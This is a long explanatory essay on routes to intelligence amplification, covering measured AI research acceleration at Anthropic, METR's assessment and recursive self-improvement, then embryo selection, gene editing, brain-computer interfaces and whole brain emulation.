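Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing the next step a person chose at points in real research sessions with the step its best model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Choosing one step is easier than choosing a research topic, and Anthropic still thought people were better at deciding which problems matter and at recognising a dead end.

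In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and then supervises while AI does most of the task. Anthropic says Claude "leads" at this level.

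By this measure Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. At AL5 an AI system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

Anthropic produced these figures from its internal messages and documents, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models overrate their own contribution, the index would be too high. Its rise from February to August should be more reliable than its level, if the method and the raters' standards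 stayed the same.

Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research has become. AI might lead a quarter of the tasks but save little time, because those tasks were quick or because checking the results took nearly as long as doing the work.

### Whether progress has become faster

Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Later estimates were similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from that for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

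As an outside check, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on training, computation and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, but they give it free use of their models.

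METR's main evidence was a capability index that combines the results of many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

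The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes further reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. But the estimate could also turn out too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

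If progress did speed up, AI need not be the reason. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results of one model, Claude Mythos, might come from an unusually large increase in the computation used to train it. METR had access to the training data and was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but called this figure very uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

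Few outsiders can check this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's text and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

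METR also thought that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in a private version of that report Anthropic put the speed-up just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

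### Why the numbers differ so much

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR does. In informal polls in October 2026, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

| Date | What the figure measures | Value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research staff's median estimate of their own output with AI, compared with none | 4 times | Anthropic, from a poll of 130 people |
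| August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| October 2026 | Staff's average estimate of their own productivity with AI, compared with none | 12 times | Anthropic staff, in polls that METR reviewed |
| October 2026 | Speed of capability growth, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

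METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

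Even if the polls are right, progress could be only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the necessary work 12 times faster and has no effect on the rest. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or just under half. The other 45 per cent might include waiting for training runs, reviewing code and deciding what to try next.

Duplicated work among researchers would explain only part of the difference. With λ at 0.6, a workforce that could do 12 times as much would make progress about 4.4 times faster, more than twice METR's estimate. So either the employees overestimate their gains or something other than research labour is holding progress back.

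### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR compared one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it. We would expect a single increase in speed if AI took over a batch of tasks and this led to no further speedup. If the loop sustained its own acceleration, the rate would keep rising.

The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not show that the rate is rising. The first was only a minimum, and METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A company's unreleased models may be well ahead of those it sells, so an acceleration can take months to appear in public data.

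The doubling is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' tentative judgement that the feedback in today's AI research is too weak to sustain acceleration. AI can double the speed of research even if each further gain in its ability adds less speed than the one before. The doubling also fits the opposite view, since research with strong feedback would double in speed as it accelerated.

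METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would stop capabilities from improving over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" of the findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Full self-improvement would require AI to take over the parts of the work it does worst. METR found that Anthropic's research still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

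People who disagree about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun may only be defining the term differently. Ord applies it to any process in which AI helps build better AI, even if people do almost all the work. In that sense, it began years ago. Others reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. By that definition, it had not begun at Anthropic in August 2026, when none of the measured work was at AL5.

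A better test of the loop will be possible once AI does nearly all of the research. Progress can now speed up just because people hand over more tasks to AI, but this will end when no tasks are left to hand over. If each new model still arrives sooner than the last, or improves more in the same time, without computation growing any faster, that would be good evidence that software returns are above 1. These measurements all concern the development of AI models, so there is no comparable evidence yet for the chip technology loop.

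## Biotechnology: genetic and medical enhancement of brains

Brains are much harder to improve than programs. But people differ in intelligence, partly because of their genes, and biologists can read a genome cheaply and change small parts of it. The simplest genetic technique is embryo selection, which parents can already buy.

### Embryo selection

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and lets the embryos grow for a few days before placing one in the womb. Clinics already take cells from embryos to test for inherited diseases. A laboratory can use the same cells to calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with, for example, their results on an intelligence test.

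If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predictions among the couple's embryos, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The best embryo should lie i standard deviations above that average. i depends only on the number of embryos, and is 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten.

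In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) took s to be 7.5 IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so their figure fits the assumption that genes account for half of the variation in IQ and that half of this genetic variation lies between siblings, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their table, which comes from a simulation of ten million couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points, as the formula predicts, but this assumes a score that perfectly predicts the genetic differences between siblings.

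### How well current scores predict

A polygenic score can predict well in the general population for reasons that don't help parents choose. Families with favourable variants may also have more money or better schools, which benefit all their children. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains that genetic differences between siblings come almost entirely from the random way parents pass on genes. Comparing siblings therefore isolates the effect of a child's own genes.

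Wolfram and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 736 pairs from an American study of children. In the British sample, the score accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in test results across the population, compared with at most 10 per cent for earlier scores. Within families, the figure was about 13 per cent. The British test has only 13 questions, so much of the variation in its results is noise. After correcting for noise and combining both samples, Wolfram and colleagues estimated a within-family effect of 0.448 standard deviations of ability for each standard deviation of the score. Squaring this effect shows that the score accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in underlying ability.

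Outsiders can't check the 16 per cent figure, because the score is part of a commercial product and the authors withheld the method behind it. A second score that they built from published results also kept most of its predictive power within families. But Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop within families in a study of twins. The new score works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Its effect was 66 per cent as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59 per cent as large in East Asian Americans, though the figure for East Asian Americans comes from only 136 children.

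For today's scores, the within-family effect gives an s of 15 × 0.448 / √2, or about 4.75 points. The division by √2 reflects that siblings have only half of the population's genetic variation. The table compares the gains with those for Shulman and Bostrom's s of 7.5. All the figures come from the formula except their 11.5 points.

| Embryos | i | Gain in IQ points if s is 7.5 | Gain in IQ points with the 2026 score |
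|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 |

By 2025 several companies were selling such predictions. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives 6 to 9 for Herasight's. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a sceptical estimate of about 6 points at best from ten embryos, so critics and sellers roughly agree on the size of the gain. It adds that a person's score can differ by about 8 points between two sittings of an IQ test.

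### Why the gains shrink

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. An eleventh embryo has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, while a 1,001st has about a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it is the best, will probably beat the previous best by less.

Real patients also gain less than the table suggests. They typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. A 2016 score that was worth about 3 points with ten embryos would have given the two groups only 0.4 and 0.7 points. The 2026 score is about 2.4 times as strong, which suggests a gain of 1 to 2 points for similar patients. Younger women with more eggs should do better.

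Selection over several generations can add much more. If choosing the best of ten embryos added 11.5 points in every generation, ten generations would add 115, provided the selected people had children with one another. The real total would be lower, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. Once every embryo carries the helpful version of a gene, that gene no longer makes one embryo better than another. Ten ordinary human generations would also take 250 years or more.

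### Generations in a laboratory

Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could remove most of this wait. In the procedure that Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would

1. test a number of embryos and select the best;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which would mature within six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
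4. repeat the cycle until large genetic changes had built up.

At six months per generation, ten generations of selection would take five years, and only embryos from the last generation would become children. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a forum discussion, traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher, which predates Shulman and Bostrom's name for it.

The main obstacle, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Branwen, in a comparison last updated no earlier than 2020, reported steady progress, mostly in rats and mice, but thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and might take decades. Breeding from a few embryos soon leads to inbreeding, so the laboratory would also need many donors or have to use part of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. The children would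 be less closely related to their intended parents than usual.

A simpler use of the same technology would be to give one couple hundreds of eggs. Branwen estimates that choosing among hundreds of embryos could gain one or two standard deviations in practice, or 15 to 30 IQ points. The 2026 score could achieve only the lower end of that range. In 2025, companies sold the weakest of these techniques, choosing among the few embryos a couple already had.

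### Gene editing

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors carry, but gene editing can add others. The gain from editing also doesn't depend on the number of embryos. Multiplex editing, which makes many changes in one cell, could in principle match many generations of selection in one step.

The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated in Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* that about 100 additional favourable variants would raise IQ by 15 points. Since thousands of variants matter, a person with the best version of every one might be 100 standard deviations above average. Nobody comes near this total because inheriting almost all the best versions by chance is extremely unlikely. Hsu accepts that IQ scores may have no meaning at that level. As evidence that such large shifts are possible, he notes that breeding has changed traits in some farm animals and crops by as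 much as 30 standard deviations.

This analogy faces two objections. The forum comment *Have people thought much about the social consequences of this?* says that breeders selected farm animals for traits such as extreme milk yield, which had little value in the wild. Natural selection had probably already used more of the easy gains in intelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) argues that a harmless genetic variant that raised intelligence enough to help people reproduce should already have spread to everyone. A variant that hasn't spread probably does some harm, so a person with all such variants might be clever but unhealthy.

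The evidence so far doesn't show large drawbacks within the normal range. In Wolfram and colleagues' sample of American children, higher scores went with fewer psychotic-like symptoms and fewer signs of attention deficit disorder, and they found no significant increase in autistic traits. Some drawbacks may also no longer matter. A variant that made the brain use more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but would do little harm where food is plentiful. None of this shows what would happen to a person with a thousand unusual variants at once, because no such person has ever lived.

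Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. A polygenic score can use a variant that tends to occur alongside the one that affects the brain. That is enough for selection, but editing such a variant achieves nothing. If only one in three of Hsu's 100 edits hit a variant that mattered, the gain would be 5 points, less than from selecting among ten embryos with today's scores. Branwen found that editing could not yet make more than a few different changes, and that each one risked damaging other parts of the genome. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the need for individual edits, but Branwen put the cost at about a billion dollars.

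### Drugs and nutrition

Drugs and supplements act on adults immediately, but their known effects are small. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a cheap supplement, added 3 IQ points. One participant estimates that giving iodine to people who lack it adds 3 or 4 points on average. Bostrom expects little from drugs.

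Treating a deficiency gives only a one-time gain. A drug that raised intelligence would help its users search for a better one, but the benefits of most drugs end when people stop taking them, and a second drug might not add to the effect of the first. Nobody has shown that drugs can improve intelligence in successive steps, as an amplification loop requires.

### Pearce's biological explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Pearce (2012) accepts that gains from improving children's genes would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he doesn't consider a singularity. He instead expects an explosion to come from adults who edit their own genes.

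These "biohackers" would begin by editing single genes and move on to hundreds. They would grow new brain cells and eventually reshape their skulls to hold larger brains. Each improvement would make them better at designing the next, with help from AI and computer simulations. Most people would not need to understand DNA, just as most computer users do not need to understand machine code. The generation time would be the time needed to design an edit, deliver it and see whether it worked, instead of the length of a childhood.

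Pearce's own example shows how hard this could be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also became more sensitive to pain. A person who copied this edit might then edit a second gene to reduce the pain, and that edit could have its own side effects. Pearce admits that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades and may be impossible because almost everyone's genome is unique. He expects biohackers to go ahead without them.

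Skipping trials saves time only if people can tell which edits work without them. Slate Star Codex mentions one variant with an effect of 0.3 IQ points, which is too small to detect in a single person, whose test results vary by several points anyway. A hundred edits at once might have a visible effect, but a biohacker would not know which ones to keep. Many variants probably affect intelligence by changing how the brain grows, and editing those in an adult would do little.

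Simulations could replace trials if they accurately predicted how an edited genome would affect a mind. But such simulations would need an extremely detailed model of the brain, and people who had that model might improve it instead of their own cells.

Another reason Pearce expects biology to matter is that he thinks digital computers are not conscious and some kinds of intelligence depend on consciousness. His explanation involves quantum effects in the brain, and he says it is not a mainstream view. Even if he is right about consciousness, a machine without those kinds of intelligence could still sustain an amplification loop if it were good enough at designing machines.

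### Childhood and the size of brains

Brains meet the first of the four requirements, because people can improve them on purpose. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument with "improvement of people" in place of the design of machines, and the new version works about as well as the original. Another objected that even someone far cleverer than John von Neumann would not have time to master every field. Improving people would therefore still require teams, as it does now.

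The main difficulty is the time people take to grow up. Iterated selection shortens the time between generations of embryos, but the final generation must still reach adulthood before it can do research. If a laboratory spent five years on ten generations, and the resulting children took 25 years to become scientists, the same unenhanced geneticists would have directed all ten generations, and one round of enhancement would have taken 30 years. The geneticists also couldn't safely make the gain in each round as large as they liked. They would have fitted their polygenic scores to people of ordinary intelligence, and couldn't know whether the predictions held at an IQ of 200 until somebody with that IQ had grown up.

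The returns are hard to judge because nobody knows how research output depends on IQ. Suppose that each pass takes 30 years and adds 30 points, and that every 15 points doubles what a researcher can produce. Output per person then quadruples every 30 years, or about 4.7 per cent growth a year. After ten passes, which take three centuries, it has risen about a millionfold. The long human childhood slows this process, but no law of nature requires it. A species whose young learned science by the age of five could make each pass in ten years.

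Brain enhancement also has physical limits, though present human brains probably haven't reached them. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, but surgical delivery or more growth after birth could get around this. Energy use and signal delay are harder to avoid. A human brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A brain twice as wide, with the same shape and tissue, would have eight times the volume and use about 160 watts, more than a whole resting body uses today. Signals would also take twice as long to cross it. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, but many thin ones carry them at about 1 metre per second, so a signal in a thin fibre already takes about 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Thicker fibres are faster but leave less room for other brain tissue.

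A brain could perhaps grow to several times its present volume within these limits, and better genes might improve its design without enlarging it. But a brain made of nerve cells inside a body could not become a million times larger or faster.

### A push for machine intelligence

In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom expects biological enhancement to make machines overtake people sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. Enhanced people could not keep up, he argues, because the limits on information processing in machines are far above those of any biological cortex, however enhanced. He still thinks it would be better on balance if more capable humans managed the transition.

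Even a small rise in average IQ could produce many more exceptional researchers. If every child gained 7 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people scoring above 145 would rise about fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.57 per cent. But Branwen doubts that more than about a tenth of the population would ever use IVF. If only a tenth of children gained the 7 points, that share would rise by only about a third. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that embryo selection alone may have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

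Iterated selection could have a much larger effect. *New Paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that it might be the only way of enhancing human intelligence, apart from whole brain emulation, that is powerful enough to change how AI development turns out. The institute could not say whether the change would be for the better. Wiser people might make AI safer, but work on making AI more powerful is easier to divide among many researchers than safety work, so it might benefit more from having cleverer researchers.

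Brain enhancement may come too late to matter for humans, because machine intelligence may arrive first. The first baby selected with polygenic scores was born in 2020 and will be 25 in 2045. If machine intelligence were impossible, a civilisation could keep improving its brains for centuries until it reached the limits of living tissue.

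## Brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation

Electronics might let a mind exceed the limits of living tissue, either by connecting a brain to a computer or by replacing it with a computer model. Surgeons have implanted brain-computer interfaces in small numbers of people with paralysis. Nobody has produced a validated emulation of any brain, even a worm's.

### What an implant reads and writes

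When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can detect. Most current implants sit in the motor cortex, the region that plans and controls movement. When the user tries to move a finger or say a word, a program trained on their earlier attempts converts the pattern of pulses into a letter, a word or a cursor movement.

In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested a brain implant that lets paralyzed people type by attempting finger movements. Each key corresponds to one finger and one of three movements (up, down or curled into the palm), which gives 30 keys for ten fingers, according to The Brighter Side's *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*. A language model then corrects the text. The system could decode the attempted movements accurately after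 as few as 30 practice sentences.

Such implants sample very little of the brain. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

An implant writes to the brain by passing current through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. This is much cruder than reading, because the current excites whatever cells are close, even if they normally carry different signals. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe implants that send signals from a video camera to surviving nerve cells in the eyes of blind people. Despite decades of work on these implants, everyone who received one was still legally blind.

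### How fast implants are

Engineers measure an interface's speed in bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten. English text carries about one bit per letter, because readers can usually guess the next letter. An expert typist who types 120 words a minute, at five letters a word, therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

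The table applies Zheng and Meister's conversion to implants that produce text.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant (faster participant in the 2026 trial) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Typing with Neuralink's implant (company figure) | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speaking through an implant | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
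| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The faster participant in the typing trial got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and the other typed 47 characters a minute. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) is the source of the figure for speech, and describes an implant that had produced 1.9 million words in nearly two years of use. So the best text implants are between a tenth and half as fast as an expert typist.

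Cursor control looks faster. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that, according to Neuralink, several participants have matched or passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people achieve with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 within a week. A year earlier, the company's best reported figure was 8.0 bits per second. These are Neuralink's own results. Cursor tests usually count choices among equally likely targets, so their rates are not strictly comparable with those for English text, which is predictable.

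Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, has reported the highest data rate for any interface. In its preclinical *SONIC* test, an implant identified tones from neural activity at over 200 bits per second, which is faster than speech conveys information, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the experimenters chose the tones, so the test measured how much an implant can read from neurons, which may be far more than anybody could deliberately express through it. The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival* reports that Paradromics has since placed its first long-term implant in a patient, to decode attempted speech. The rate for that patient will also depend on how fast they try to talk.

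### Whether the brain is the bottleneck

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, wants a fast link between brains and computers because he thinks fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. They collected measurements of typing, video games, memory contests and laboratory tasks, and concluded that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second whatever the task. That figure is a rough centre, since their entries range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. They also list a study of 17 languages that measured speech at 39 bits per second, three times the rate in the table above, because it measured the information in syllables instead of letters.

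Their best evidence that the hands are not the bottleneck comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube, then puts on a blindfold and turns the cube's faces to solve it. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should take much less time than turning it, but these solvers typically spend about equal time on each.

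A person transmits only about 10 bits per second. Slow neurons don't explain this limit, since the senses take in about a billion bits per second and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10. Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit comes from thinking about one thing at a time, because brains evolved to steer a body that can be in only one place and abstract thought still uses the same machinery. They predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, no faster than he could by telephone.

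Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies and senses, so there could still be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant could reach. Jiang still expects the gains to shrink as implants improve. An implant that read more of the brain would also pick up words that the person considered and rejected, or merely read silently. Someone would still have to select what to say and confirm it, which takes time however many electrodes there are.

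Paradromics replies that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second, far more than 10. This rate matters for a paralysed person who wants to control a robotic arm. But controlling a body can require a faster channel than the mind directing it needs. Jiang gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube, which takes many finely timed muscle movements but only one decision.

Even a much higher limit on how fast people can output information might not help research. At 10 bits per second, a scientist could write about 58,000 words in an eight-hour day. Scientists write far less than that, so writing speed is not what holds science back.

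### More memory and linked brains

A defender of interfaces could reply that new kinds of access matter more than speed. An implant might give the brain a memory store that it uses as its own, or link it directly to another brain.

A brain implant connected to an external memory store could send a query quickly, since picking one document out of a billion takes 30 bits, or three seconds at 10 bits per second. Delivering the answer is harder. If the person has to read it, the implant does little that a phone doesn't already do. To do better, it would have to write the answer into the brain in whatever form the brain uses for knowledge, and nobody knows how to do that. Different brains may also store the same fact in different ways.

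Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts into the brain, but argues that it could not simply install skills, because a skilled pianist's brain activity fits their own hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, and would not fit anyone else's.

Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who learned at the highest rate for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If an implant could write knowledge into the brain at a million bits per second, it could transfer that much in about nine hours. It would also greatly shorten the wait for genetically enhanced children to become scientists.

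Links between human brains have so far carried only simple signals, such as a yes or a no. Even a link that carried words would give two scientists little more than a conversation. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the human brain, is a much better natural link. It has about 200 million fibres, roughly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. But it grows together with the two halves, and adult brains might never learn to use a connection added later.

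At past rates, the technology would also take nearly 90 years to go from recording 1,000 neurons at once to recording 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the number researchers can record has doubled about every five years. Optical methods have recently moved faster, reaching about a million neurons in mice, but they need direct access to the brain and often genetic engineering. Cleverer engineers could speed up this progress, but each new implant would still need surgery, and its user would need time to heal and learn to use it.

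Hutter argues that an intelligence explosion in a merged mind would happen in its artificial part. This seems right for any interface like today's, because the computer can double in speed while the brain stays the same.

### How to emulate a brain

An emulation would remove the biological part. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain. An emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it couldn't.

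Building an emulation involves four main steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain.
2. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
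4. Researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and run the model with a real or simulated body that supplies it with sensations.

The first step is the hardest to scale up. No method can record more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the best results so far are about 80 per cent in young zebrafish and 50 per cent in the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that recording such a large share of neurons will ever be possible in humans, though nanoscale recording devices might allow it if they could be built.

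The alternative is to infer a neuron's function from its structure. Researchers could learn the rules in small animals, where they can measure both, and apply them to human brains. There is some evidence that this can work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But the rules would also have to cover hundreds of signalling chemicals, and nobody knows how many of these details an emulation needs.

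### How far the mapping has got

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, with errors corrected |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

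A wiring diagram, or connectome, is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but models based on it still reproduce only some basic behaviours. Models of the fruit fly's whole brain are more encouraging, and have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming.

With present methods, about 30,000 electron microscopes would take a decade to scan a human brain, and the images would fill more than 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. In the human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

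These numbers are falling quickly. The cost of mapping one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish. AI tracing now makes at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, and new compression methods can shrink the images up to 128-fold. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are larger. A further thousandfold reduction would bring the cost to $8.6 billion, which a large government programme could afford. Scanning has no deadline, since preserved tissue can be stored for as long as necessary.

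### How much computation an emulation needs

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated about 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain if it is enough to model when each neuron fires. If the model has to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, the figure rises to about 10²². Tracking individual molecules would take about 10⁴³, which no foreseeable computer could supply.

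More recent estimates for simple models are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain requires 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At those rates, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would require 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. A recent AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would require about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Human neurons may need more than mouse neurons.

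Computers of about this size already exist. A group led by Lu ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The group estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre blocks, each containing a vast number of neurons. The model reproduced some broad patterns of brain activity, but it was not a copy of any person's brain and had nobody's memories. The speed of such models now depends mainly on computer memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, and their accuracy depends on measurements that nobody has yet made.

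### What an emulation would add to the loop

A working emulation would be a program, so its owners could copy it, pause it and run it faster. The greatest gain for the amplification loop is that nobody would have to educate the copies. If an emulation of a trained physicist occupied 2 petabytes, copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two days.

Running one faster than a living brain requires more chips and quick communication between them. If the model calculates the state of every neuron once per millisecond of brain time, then at 1,000 times human speed it would have to finish each step in a microsecond, during which light travels only 300 metres. A computer spread across several large buildings would be too slow for this. A compact one might be fast enough, but it would have to run at least 65,000 times faster than Lu's model did.

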